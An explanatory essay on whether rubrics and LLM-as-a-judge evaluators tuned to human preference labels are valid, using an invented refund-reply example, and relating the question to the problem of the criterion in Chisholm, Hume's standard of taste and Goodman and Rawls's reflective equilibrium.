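# The validity of AI evaluation rubrics and automated judges calibrated on human preference labels

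## What human preference labels, rubrics and automated judges are

Language models produce answers, summaries and reports for which no answer key exists, so developers need another way to grade whether one model writes better than another or whether a change to a model helped. They rely largely on three tools, often using one to build another. A *preference label* is a person's recorded choice between two outputs, or their rating of a single output. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, for scoring an output. An *automated judge* is a language model that compares or scores outputs in place of a person. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

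Labels are slow and expensive to collect. With rubrics and automated judges, evaluators can use a small number of labels to assess a very large number of outputs. The usual evidence that this works is that the judge's verdicts agree with people's labels.

### A refund question

An invented example shows how preference labels, rubrics and automated judges are used together. A customer of an online shop writes that her headphones crackle, that they arrived 26 days ago, and that she would like her money back. The shop gives a full refund if faulty goods arrive back at its warehouse within 30 days of delivery, so she has four days left to get them there.

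A language model drafts two replies to a customer who wants to return a product that crackles. Answer A is short and warm. It apologizes for the crackle, confirms that the customer is within the 30-day return period, and links to the return form. Answer B is drier and twice as long. It opens with two sentences about trying another cable, then warns that the parcel has to reach the warehouse within four days, recommends a courier, and links to the same form.

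Three raters read both replies and choose the more helpful one. Two pick A because it answers the question immediately and kindly. The third picks B because a customer who follows A may post the parcel on day 29 and get nothing. Each choice is a preference label. Combining several raters' labels is called *aggregation*. The developer does this by majority vote and stores a single line, "A beats B".

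Next the developer reads A, asks what makes it good, and writes a rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer within two sentences whether she can have a refund | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the customer's trouble | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Links to the return form | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stays under 80 words | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The rubric has no line about the deadline, since A does not mention the deadline.

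The developer then gives a second language model, the judge, the customer's message, the policy and both replies, and asks which reply is better. The judge first picks B, perhaps because the policy in the prompt makes the four days matter. The developer has recorded A as the correct verdict, so treats B as an error. The judge still picks B when the rubric is added to the prompt, but picks A when the developer also adds a sentence against rewarding extra detail. After more edits of this sort across 200 such pairs, the judge picks the majority's choice on 180 of them. The developer reports 90 per cent agreement with humans and uses the judge to evaluate thousands of replies that no person will read.

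Real rubrics and judges vary more than this. The glossary in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a rubric as a framework developed with domain experts, with discrete scoring levels and explicit criteria for each. Many developers now generate rubrics automatically, and *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of such rubrics, sorts the methods into three groups: prompting a language model for criteria, extracting them from documents that people wrote, and inferring them from preference pairs. The refund rubric is a small example of the third, made by hand. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a general description of a judge as a function that takes an output and a criterion, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a verdict, an explanation, suggestions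 for improvement, or some mixture of these. The judge may score outputs singly, in pairs or in lists.

### Two meanings of calibration

In the refund case, *calibration* means adjusting a judge or a rubric until its verdicts match people's labels. Practitioners also use the word this way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises product teams to calibrate model graders closely with human experts, so they can be confident that the two sets of grades diverge little.

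In forecasting, calibration concerns stated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated when it rains on 70 per cent of the days she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. A judge can be calibrated in this sense without being calibrated on human preference labels, and vice versa.

The difference shows up in the *reward model*, a model that turns preference labels into a numerical score for each output, which developers then use to train other models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard version. For a prompt $x$ and two answers with scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

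$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, averaged over all the pairs. This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in each pair.

Suppose the developer trains a model on all three labels for the refund pair separately. If $p$ is the probability of A, the average loss is $-\tfrac{2}{3}\log p - \tfrac{1}{3}\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 2/3$, a score gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. That probability is calibrated in the forecaster's sense, since two of the three raters chose A. If the developer uses only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. Both models put A above B, so both agree perfectly with the majority, but the model trained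 on the majority label contains no information about the third rater's choice.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result, on repetition or across raters. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the *construct*, the quality it is meant to measure, such as helpfulness or legal soundness. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error, which scatters repeated measurements, as a problem of reliability, and systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction, as a problem of validity.

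Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose all three raters in the refund case believe that the 30 days run until the customer *posts* the parcel. They all pick A, and a judge fitted to their labels could match them perfectly, but A is wrong because the parcel arrives on day 32. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, makes the same point about five reviewers who share one misunderstanding.

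Validity comes in several forms. *Criterion validity* is agreement with another measure already accepted as the standard. The developer's 90 per cent is a claim of criterion validity, and it is only as reliable as the majority labels used as the standard. *Construct validity* is the broader question of whether the score tracks the construct at all, and no single figure is enough to settle it. Chehbouni and colleagues list seven components of construct validity, taken from earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach. One is content validity, which requires a measure to cover every relevant aspect of the construct. The refund rubric lacks it because no line covers the deadline. Another is predictive validity, which the shop could test only by checking whether customers who received high-scoring replies later got their money.

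Validity is also a property of how the scores are interpreted, not of the judge itself. The refund judge, for example, may measure friendliness well.

An automated judge can be steady under harmless edits and still miss most of the changes it should detect. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some of their edits, such as a change of register, left the correct verdict alone. Others altered it, by deleting a hedge or widening the population that the claim covers, and human annotators decided in which direction. The researchers compared the judges at settings where all were steady. On average, the judges kept their verdict under 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits, but changed it under only 31.9 per cent of the edits that called for a change. As Chen and colleagues point out,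 a judge that always gave the same verdict would score even higher on steadiness. These figures concern overclaiming in science and may not carry over to customer support.

Reliability statistics can also mislead because they can reflect the answers instead of the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known. KR-20, a common coefficient of internal consistency, reflects how similarly the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no errors would also have scored about 0.52. In simulation, with the judge's error rate fixed, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by varying only how much the answers differed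 in quality.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with known verdicts was more informative. The judge credited 10.4 per cent of the items that an answer lacked and rejected 0.1 per cent of those the answer contained. An error this lopsided is systematic, so rerunning the judge would be a poor way to find it.

### Where developers use automated judges

The most visible use of automated judges is in benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, describes automatically graded evaluations, often with a language model as the grader, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities. The network recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, so criterion validity, with human labels as the criterion, is close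 to official advice. The network also warns in the same document that deciding to automate can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily.

Product teams that use automated judges usually have people check outputs too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that run AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate deployed agents, 52 per cent used a model as judge, 74 per cent had people check outputs, and 39 per cent did both. In the teams interviewed for the study, the judge gave each response a confidence score. The teams sent responses with low scores to experts and spot-checked a random share of the rest.

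Human reviewers can also be wrong. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether a business agent has completed its task. For one agent, the judge alone was right 75.6 per cent of the time, human reviewers alone 67.9 per cent, and the two together 82.1 per cent. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking is only suggestive. Still, a judge fitted to that team's ordinary reviews would have learned from unreliable labels.

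Preference labels, rubrics and automated judges have the most influence when they are used to train models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the older procedure, in which annotators choose between two answers, a reward model converts the choices into scores, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Judges can now supply the reward directly, and rubrics can also serve as rewards. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that reward signals, model comparison and the selection of training data now depend on judges' verdicts.

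### Two questions from the refund case

The developer built the rubric from an answer the raters preferred, then adjusted the judge until its verdicts matched their preferences. Can agreement with the raters' labels show that the judge is any good?

A developer who tests the judge on 100 fresh pairs, newly labelled by the same raters, learns whether the fit extends beyond the pairs used for tuning, and plenty of judges would fail that test. But if the raters habitually overlook deadlines, they will overlook them in the fresh pairs too, and a judge that does the same will score higher for it. To catch this fault, the shop needs an *independent check*, which is evidence about quality obtained without the labels or habits of judgement under test. The shop could use its own ledger, which records who got a refund.

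Anthropic gives a similar example in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A model grades the agent's empathy and clarity against a rubric, while a separate check, which needs no rater, looks up whether the refund went through. It is much harder to say what could verify the agent's empathy in the same way.

The majority vote discarded the third rater's label, and the 90 per cent figure does not show how much disagreement was lost this way. If all 200 pairs split two to one, a judge that matches the majority on 90 per cent of them matches a randomly chosen rater only 63 per cent of the time ($0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$).

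She read "helpful" as "gets the customer her money", while the other two read it as "answers quickly and kindly". The instruction allowed both readings, so she wasn't being careless. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general defect in how evaluators validate judges. Evaluators collect several ratings per item, merge them into one "gold" label and measure the judge against that label, even though the criteria have more than one valid interpretation for many items.

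Tallam argues that raters should not decide some of these cases. If reviewers split over whether a support bot should offer a refund at once or push for troubleshooting first, she says, they disagree about business policy, which the company should settle rather than leave to a vote among hired annotators. Outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone settled such a disagreement. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long generated texts. More than half did not report whether the human reviewers agreed with one another, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

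## The circle between good judges and good cases

We need a standard to sort good cases from bad ones, but we seem to need cases already known to be good or bad to check whether the standard works. Philosophers call this the *problem of the criterion*. It goes back at least to Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of the second or third century, and it comes up again in Hume's 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", which discusses who is fit to judge a poem.

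### The wheel

Sextus collected patterns of argument, called modes, that lead a person to suspend judgement. The *reciprocal mode* applies when the evidence meant to confirm a claim is convincing only to people who already accept the claim. The sceptic can't use either to establish the other, so he suspends judgement about both.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains, this mode works together with two others. Someone who defends a claim offers a ground for it, then a ground for that ground, and so on. The chain must either go on forever, return to the claim it started from, or stop at something the defender simply assumes. So a defender who avoids the circle may still be left with an endless regress or a bare assumption.

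Montaigne revived the problem in the sixteenth century and compared it to being on a wheel. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm paraphrases him in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982): to tell true appearances from false ones, we need a procedure. To know that the procedure is good, we have to know that it tells them apart, and we can't know that unless we already know which appearances are true.

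Chisholm illustrates the problem with an example from Descartes, in which someone sorts a pile of apples. Good apples have their own look, feel and taste, so the sorter has a method before he starts. We have no such method for beliefs. To recommend science and common sense because they produce good beliefs, we must already be able to tell good beliefs from bad. Chisholm's sceptic then asks why anyone who can do that needs a method.

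### Three answers, and what each assumes

Chisholm separates two questions. Question A asks what we know. Question B asks how we are to decide whether we know something.

Those whom Chisholm calls *methodists* answer question B first and use that answer to settle question A. Locke, for instance, held that a belief is credible only if it bears the right relation to the believer's sensations. Chisholm objects that Locke never explains how he arrived at such a sweeping criterion, so the choice looks arbitrary. He also objects that when Hume applied the criterion strictly, he had to reject nearly everything people take themselves to know, including that there are trees and houses.

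*Particularists* work in the opposite direction, from known cases to a criterion. G. E. Moore raises his hand and says that he knows it is a hand, and that any theory that implies otherwise should be rejected. The particularist collects enough cases of this sort and then formulates rules from them. One such rule is to trust the senses unless something about the occasion gives us a reason for suspicion. Chisholm compares this procedure to the way Aristotle fitted the rules of the syllogism to arguments he already knew to be good or bad.

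The sceptic holds that we can't answer A before B, or B before A, and therefore can't answer either.

Chisholm sides with the particularists but admits that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* goes further, arguing that the particularist not only has trouble persuading his opponents but also has no reason for his starting cases, because giving one would mean starting somewhere else. Robert Amico objected that Chisholm gives no independent grounds for rejecting the other two positions. Chisholm replied that particularism at least lets philosophers give a reasonable account of knowledge, and that the problem has no solution.

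The sceptic also assumes that neither question can be answered independently of the other, and that if so, neither can be answered at all. Philosophers have disputed both assumptions. Some revise cases and criteria against each other, a method known as reflective equilibrium, and so deny that either has to come first. Philosophers do not even agree on how many positions are available. Andrew Cling counts eight that avoid scepticism, while Pickavance (2011) argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* that there are only two solutions, one of them sceptical.

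Particularism is the relevant answer for a standard drawn from approved cases, and Chisholm's own examples show its limit. A rule fitted to known cases can guide us in new ones, but it can't add support to the cases it came from. If Moore were wrong about his hand, a rule fitted to that judgement would reproduce the mistake.

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher whom Chisholm counts as a particularist, gives an example in which the mistake does come to light. A traveller of good judgement takes a wrong track without suspecting it, and others follow him. When the road ends in a coal pit, it takes no great judgement to see that he went wrong. The travellers don't first have to settle who the best judge of roads is, because the pit is there whatever they think.

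### Hume's argument for better and worse taste

There may be no independent fact that settles matters of taste. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) presents the view that beauty exists in the mind of whoever looks or reads, not in things, so a thousand people can feel differently about one object without any of them being mistaken. Hume found much of this persuasive, but he couldn't accept that all tastes are equal. He thought that ranking John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, level with Milton was as absurd as claiming that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. In the essay, he tries to reconcile these two views.

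Hume begins with works that people have long admired. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased them in Paris and London in Hume's day, despite every change of religion, government and language. Prejudice may bring a bad poet into fashion for a while, but foreigners and later generations see his faults. Commentators call this the *test of time*. Hume infers from it that certain qualities naturally please people and others displease them.

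If human nature is so uniform, people should agree more than they do. Hume explains the disagreement by saying that many people are in no condition to judge. A man with a fever wouldn't trust his palate to judge flavours, and a man with jaundice wouldn't claim to judge colours. Feelings about art are even more easily disturbed, and need a calm mind and close attention.

Critics can also generalise from what has pleased people. These generalisations are the *rules of art*, which Hume describes as observations about what people in all countries and ages have enjoyed. He gives few examples, but Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, finds one in Hume's moral philosophy: painters and sculptors should balance their figures, because an unbalanced figure suggests a fall and an injury.

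Such rules depend on people's feelings. The Italian poet Ariosto tells incoherent stories and mixes the comic with the serious, but Hume thinks readers enjoy him anyway, for his clarity and invention. If they enjoyed the incoherence itself, Hume says, it wouldn't be a fault, and critics should give up the rule against it.

Last comes the person he calls a *true judge*, who has five qualities:

- delicacy of taste, which lets her notice small beauties and blemishes that others miss;
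- practice in the particular art, including more than one look at the same work;
- comparison, that is, acquaintance with works of many kinds and degrees of merit;
- freedom from prejudice, so that she can take up the viewpoint of the audience for which the artist made the work;
- strong sense, with which she grasps how the parts fit together and whether the work achieves its purpose.

Hume calls the joint verdict of such judges "the true standard of taste and beauty", so no single critic sets the standard.

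Hume also doesn't expect true judges to agree about everything. A man may love Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty, and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. One reader forgives twenty faults for one splendid passage, while another can't stop noticing the faults. Hume considers such preferences innocent and thinks no standard could decide between them. A critic is at fault only if he condemns every style but his own. So when two judges differ, somebody still has to work out whether one of them has missed something or they merely differ in age and temperament.

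### Kivy's three steps

Hume saw that his judges would be hard to find. Having described them, he asks by what marks we can know them and how we can tell them from pretenders, and he admits that the questions are embarrassing. S. G. Brown accused him of arguing in a circle in 1938. Later discussions mostly start from a paper of 1967 by Peter Kivy, who stated the apparent circle in three steps. In paraphrase:

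1. Good works of art are the works that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are the critics who have the five qualities.
3. Critics who have the five qualities are the critics who approve good works of art.

The first two steps are not circular by themselves, because we could check whether a critic has the qualities, ask her what she admires, and conclude that those works are good. The argument becomes circular at step 3 if approving good works is our only evidence that someone has the qualities.

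Suppose one school of critics admires Milton and a rival school admires Ogilby. The Miltonists say that Milton is good because good critics approve of him, and that they are good critics because they approve of poets like Milton. The Ogilbyites can say the same about Ogilby. Each school passes its own test, so a newcomer can't use the three steps to decide which one to believe.

### Attempts to break the circle

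Kivy tried to defend Hume by considering the qualities of a good judge one at a time. We can recognise good sense without looking at what a person thinks of paintings, because we can check their reasoning against facts. We can also recognise prejudice independently. If a critic praises her brother's novels and condemns his rival's, we can see her bias without knowing which novels are good. Windsor accepts this part of the argument.

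Kivy thought that practice and comparison do depend on good art. Windsor disagrees, because a critic needs to have seen many works of different kinds, including bad ones. Someone who had seen only masterpieces would have trouble judging how bad a bad painting is.

Kivy's proposal for the remaining trait, delicacy, is weaker. Hume says elsewhere that delicacy of taste resembles *delicacy of passion*, a tendency to respond to life's events with strong emotion. Kivy suggests that we could look for people with delicate passions, whom we can recognise without mentioning art, and expect to find delicate taste among them. But Hume recommends cultivating taste as a consolation for the sorrows that delicate passions bring. As Windsor points out, that advice would make little sense if people with delicate passions generally had delicate taste already. Delicate taste also seems to be a different ability,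 since it involves noticing things rather than feeling events strongly.

Jeffrey Wieand defends Hume by separating what makes a work good from how we identify true judges. The verdicts of true judges may make some works beautiful, even though we can't reliably tell who those judges are. The distinction is sound, and it shows that the circle concerns our knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust those who prefer Milton or those who prefer Ogilby. Wieand concedes that it leaves the standard practically useless, and Windsor adds that it also removes our reason for believing there is a standard. Hume in particular couldn't accept such a standard, because he held that an idea has meaning only if we can trace it to some experience.

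James Noxon accepts the circle and defends it as a description of history. It's hard to see how works survive except through the admiration of people who care deeply about art, or how a connoisseur earns his reputation except by appreciating such works. Museums, academies and publishers probably do operate in roughly this way. But Noxon has described how reputations arise, and Hume wanted to show that some tastes are *better* than others. The Ogilbyites could also have built museums, and an accurate account of how they came to honour one another's judgement would give an outsider no reason to share it.

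### Windsor's way out

Windsor argues that Hume's argument isn't circular, because Hume can identify good works without relying on true judges. Ordinary readers in many countries and centuries have admired Homer. We can establish this by counting the countries and centuries, without deciding which readers had delicate taste.

The argument then runs in one direction. We identify a set of good works by the lasting admiration they have received. Critics study these works and draw out rules about which qualities please and which displease. We can then use the rules to test whether a person notices those qualities when they are faint or mixed with others. People who pass have delicate taste, and if they also have the other four qualities of a good judge, we can ask them about works too new or obscure to be judged by the test of time.

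We need the rules because we can't identify fine judges by asking who likes Homer. Nearly everybody likes him, which is how he passed the test of time. A fine judge differs from an ordinary one in her ability to point to particular qualities that others have missed.

Windsor imagines two friends at the National Gallery in London who disagree about which of two Caravaggios is better, *The Supper at Emmaus* or *Salome Receives the Head of John the Baptist*. One points out that in the *Supper*, a disciple with outstretched arms has a receding hand that is too big for the perspective. The other hadn't noticed this but agrees that it is a flaw. One such case proves little, but if the same thing happens with painting after painting, the second friend has good reason to admit that the first has the more delicate taste.

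The hand is a flaw only under a rule about proportion. That rule suits the Italian baroque but would be silly for a cubist portrait, so Windsor treats the rules as evidence, which further considerations can override. The rules are also piecemeal, and we learn very little from the hand about how good the *Supper* is as a whole. Windsor suggests that this is why Hume makes the judges his standard and uses the rules only to identify them.

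If Windsor is right, true judges can't be the source of the rules, although some other readers of Hume have held that they are. We use the rules to pick the judges, so if the judges also supplied the rules, the account would be circular again.

### The key in the cask

Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza try a highly regarded cask of wine. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. The others laugh at both. When somebody empties the cask, they find an old key tied to a leather thong at the bottom.

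The key proves that there was iron and leather in the wine, which makes it very likely that the kinsmen had tasted what they claimed to taste. It is good evidence because it was in the cask whatever anyone tasted, and because the people who had laughed at the kinsmen could see it for themselves. Hume remarks that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. A careful bystander might also notice that each man reported only one of the two materials.

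Finding the key doesn't establish whether the wine was good or whether a hint of iron makes wine worse. Everyone at the tasting, including the kinsmen, agreed that the wine was good, and they would presumably have said so even if the cask had held only wine. Most drinkers think that iron makes wine worse, but their evidence is what they enjoy, not what is found in the barrel. Windsor points out that the story still needs something to connect detecting an ingredient with judging quality.

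Hume fills the gap with the rules of art, and writes that producing an accepted rule is like finding the key. The comparison is only partly right, because the key is a piece of iron, while a rule sums up what many people have enjoyed in the past. A rule can stand in for the key only if those people formed their preferences independently of the critic we want to test.

Hume also describes a different use of rules, which works even without that separation. A good critic can silence a bad one by stating a principle, showing him examples where his own taste agrees with it, and then proving that the same principle covers the work in dispute. The bad critic then has to give up either the principle or his verdict. This shows that he is inconsistent, but not that the principle is correct. Two critics brought up on the same bad principle would have no reason to argue.

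### Caravaggio and the test of time

Windsor's solution depends on durable admiration being separate from critics' opinions. Caravaggio's case makes this doubtful. He fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and the public rediscovered him only in the early twentieth. A test that missed his work for more than two hundred years is at best slow. Windsor also mentions the opposite case, the American painter Thomas Kinkade, whom the public loved and critics did not.

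Windsor suggests that neither painter need be a counterexample to Hume's test, if people in two centuries still admire Caravaggio and have long forgotten Kinkade. This reply is a little too easy, because Hume doesn't say how many nations and ages are enough. If we can always wait another two hundred years, no result can ever count against the test.

The way Caravaggio's reputation fell and recovered is more troubling than the delay. Historians often blame its decline on attacks by Giovanni Baglione, a rival painter who also wrote his biography, and Hume could attribute that decline to prejudice. But historians usually credit his rediscovery to an art critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration, as long as it becomes general and lasts.

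That preserves independence in the sense Windsor needs against Kivy, because the definition of passing the test doesn't mention good critics. It does less to make the test independent evidence. If Longhi persuaded ten thousand museum visitors to admire Caravaggio, their approval would add little to the evidence of his own, because many of them would probably have been wrong if he had been. Hume strengthens this worry near the end of his essay, where he says that people of delicate taste gain an ascendancy in society, that their enthusiasm usually prevails, and that every convert to a real poet causes further conversions.

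Homer is a better case than Caravaggio because his readers in Athens and London spoke different languages and lived under different religions and governments, so a fashion among critics in one city is less likely to explain their agreement. That doesn't rule fashion out, since generations of schoolmasters also handed Homer down.

### What makes the qualities good

Kivy raised a further objection, which recent interpreters tend to take more seriously than the circle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*. Saying that a critic has "good sense" both describes and praises her. Hume hoped to turn disputes about value into disputes about fact, but Kivy thinks he only moved the value judgement back a step, because we now have to judge whether the critic's sense is good and her comparisons are the right ones.

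Hume answers that whether a person has the qualities is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". This seems fair, at least for good sense and freedom from prejudice. We can spot a fallacy in a critic's argument without consulting our feelings about art.

Nick Zangwill's objection is harder to answer. Even if we can establish who has the qualities, how do we know that they are good qualities for a critic unless we already understand what makes one aesthetic judgement better than another? We might establish that a woman has studied four thousand paintings, but we would still need to show that this makes her a better judge than someone who has studied four.

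Hume appeals to agreement here too, since he thinks everyone will acknowledge that such a person deserves to be heard. Windsor isn't convinced that everyone would. Clement Greenberg, one of the best-known critics of the twentieth century, deliberately judged paintings without practising with them first. Some dance music may be best appreciated drunk, when the listener's good sense is impaired. Víctor Durà-Vilà has argued that a critic sometimes also needs courage, which isn't on Hume's list, to champion work that others despise.

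Part of Zangwill's question does seem testable. We could compare practised and unpractised critics of 1650 by checking whose favourites people still admired in 1850. If the practised critics did better, that would be evidence that practice improves judgment. The comparison would be worthless, though, if the practised critics had also chosen what hung in the galleries during those two centuries. It also assumes that lasting admiration is a sign of merit, so the result would not persuade anyone who rejects that assumption.

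Windsor himself would fix the problem by giving up the idea of one standard for all art. He proposes separate "worlds" of shared feeling, each with its own principles and criteria for a good critic. This deals with the dance music example and accounts better for how far culture shapes taste, but it also makes independent evidence scarcer. Within a small world, admirers are likely to have learned from the same teachers, and there may be no separate audiences, like those of Athens and London, whose judgments can be compared.

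### The independence condition

A standard drawn from approved cases can test whether further judgements are correct only if somebody identified at least some of those cases without relying on the judgement under test. This condition comes from the debate over Hume, but it applies well beyond art.

Chisholm's example of sorting apples can illustrate the problem. A grocer inspects a hundred apples and passes sixty. He notices that all sixty are red and firm, so he makes that his rule and trains an assistant to follow it. The assistant sorts the same hundred and agrees with him on every one. The grocer now knows that his assistant sorts as he does, which is useful. But if twelve of the sixty have worms that left no mark on the skin, both of them have passed bad apples that fit the rule, and they would pass others like them in a new delivery.

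The grocer can find the worms by cutting apples open, and he doesn't have to cut all sixty. If he picks ten at random, he can expect to find worms in two, and the chance of finding none is only about one in eleven. He can also keep the rule, which may still be a decent guide once he knows how often it fails.

The other route has to be actually separate. A second grocer who learned the trade in the same shop adds little, just as Longhi's readers add little to Longhi. The other route will also rest on an assumption of its own, so it doesn't permanently escape Chisholm's wheel. Cutting an apple open shows that there is a worm in it, but it takes a further judgement to say that worms make apples bad. The grocer, his assistant and their customers already share that judgement, and they can rely on it without first agreeing on who is better at judging apples by their skins.

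## Correcting standards and judgements against each other

Defenders of reflective equilibrium accept that standards and judgements about cases depend on each other, but say this need not be harmful if people revise both until the two agree. John Rawls named the method in 1971, although he had already advocated essentially the same method earlier, as Cath notes in *Reflective Equilibrium* (2016). Rawls credited the idea to Nelson Goodman, who had used it to explain what makes reasoning valid.

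### Goodman's virtuous circle

In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), Goodman asked why some predictions are better than others. He thought it hopeless to seek a guarantee that bread will nourish us tomorrow because it nourished us yesterday, so he looked at how we justify a step in logic. We show that the step follows a valid rule, but he argued that we call a rule valid because it fits the particular inferences we make and accept. He admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular" and called the circle a virtuous one. We change a rule if it would commit us to a bad inference, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we would rather keep. Once rules and inferences agree, Goodman thought, neither needs further justification.

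His lecture contains adjustments in both directions. Goodman was looking for a rule about when evidence confirms a hypothesis, and he began with two that sound harmless:

1. A statement confirms a hypothesis if it follows from the hypothesis.
2. Whatever confirms a statement also confirms everything that follows from that statement.

The statements "this wire conducts electricity" and "the moon is made of cheese" are unrelated, but joining them with "and" makes a statement that implies both. By rule 1, the first statement confirms the joint statement. By rule 2, it then also confirms the second, so the fact that the wire conducts electricity is evidence that the moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any pair of statements. Nobody accepts such inferences, so Goodman, following the philosopher Carl Hempel, narrowed rule 1 so that a general hypothesis is supported only by its instances.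 For example, a piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the hypothesis that all copper does.

The narrower rule also has an odd result. A sheet of white paper is an instance of "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", which is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black". So we could apparently study ravens without looking at any. This time Goodman kept the rule and corrected the judgement that the result is absurd. He argued that it seems absurd only because we bring in knowledge that the example leaves out, such as that the world is full of black things that aren't ravens. If the paper really were our only evidence, it would equally support the hypothesis that there are no ravens at all.

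Goodman compared this procedure to defining a word. A definition of "fish" has to fit most of what people call fish, but we accept one that excludes whales, even though people used to call them fish. A teacher does much the same thing when she changes her marking scheme after reading the first thirty essays and then re-marks some of them.

### Rawls's competent judges

Rawls had already taken a similar approach to morality in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted principles for deciding between people's conflicting interests. Part of his evidence for a principle was that good judges of such conflicts already decide as if they were following it, and that evidence would be worthless if "good judge" just meant someone who follows the principle. So, like Hume with his true judges, Rawls described competent judges by their traits:

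- at least normal intelligence;
- the general knowledge of an average intelligent person, and knowledge of the facts of the case;
- reasonableness, which means that she follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for her own biases;
- sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from experience or imagination, so that she can weigh each as carefully as if it were hers.

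Rawls also explained why he chose these traits. Experience shows that intelligence, knowledge and an open mind help people find things out in any field. Ideologies, he said, treat membership of a race or class as a sign of competence, though it has no known connection with finding things out. His explanation for sympathy is weaker, because he says only that people believe it is necessary for fair decisions.

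Rawls then used only the judges' *considered judgements*. In a considered judgement, the judge has nothing to fear or gain from the decision, has looked into a real conflict and heard everyone's side, and feels certain. Two further conditions bear on circularity and disagreement. The judge must not have reached her verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because we can't honestly test a principle on decisions people made by using it. Competent judges at other times and places must also have decided similar cases the same way. If a third decide one way, a third the other way, and a third can't decide, Rawls discards all of those verdicts.

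The ban on consciously using principles protects less than it seems to, because it covers only the principles a judge can notice herself using. Someone brought up on a principle may apply it without noticing, and her verdicts will then agree with it because of her upbringing. Rawls dropped the ban in later versions, according to the Harvard seminar notes *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007).

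It's sensible to start from cases on which competent people agree, but requiring agreement also has a drawback, because people mostly need principles for the cases on which they disagree. A principle that fits every agreed case may still be useless for the others.

### How people use a principle to overturn a judgement

Rawls thought a reasonable principle must do more than reproduce the judges' verdicts. Competent judges must also come to accept it after open discussion. They must be able to use it to settle hard cases, such as the long dispute over punishment, in a way nearly all of them accept. Finally, they must be willing to keep the principle when it conflicts with some of their considered judgements.

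Rawls uses blame as an example of such a conflict. Competent people often blame someone for a trait that person would have had regardless of their choices, yet they also accept the rule that nobody deserves moral blame for such a trait. When someone points out the conflict, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule. Rawls hoped to find an explanation for the original mistake, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias, but he didn't insist on one.

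He should probably have given that explanation more weight. Without it, we know only that people felt differently after thinking about a principle, and their first reaction may have been the right one. We can check whether a belief about the facts is false. Rawls himself discussed the Inquisition, which justified persecuting heretics by claiming that their teaching led other people to damnation. One of his principles lets us sacrifice one person's interests to another's only if there is evidence that the two conflict. He judged the persecution unjust because no such evidence supported the Inquisition's claim, and people can look for that evidence without consulting their feelings about heretics.

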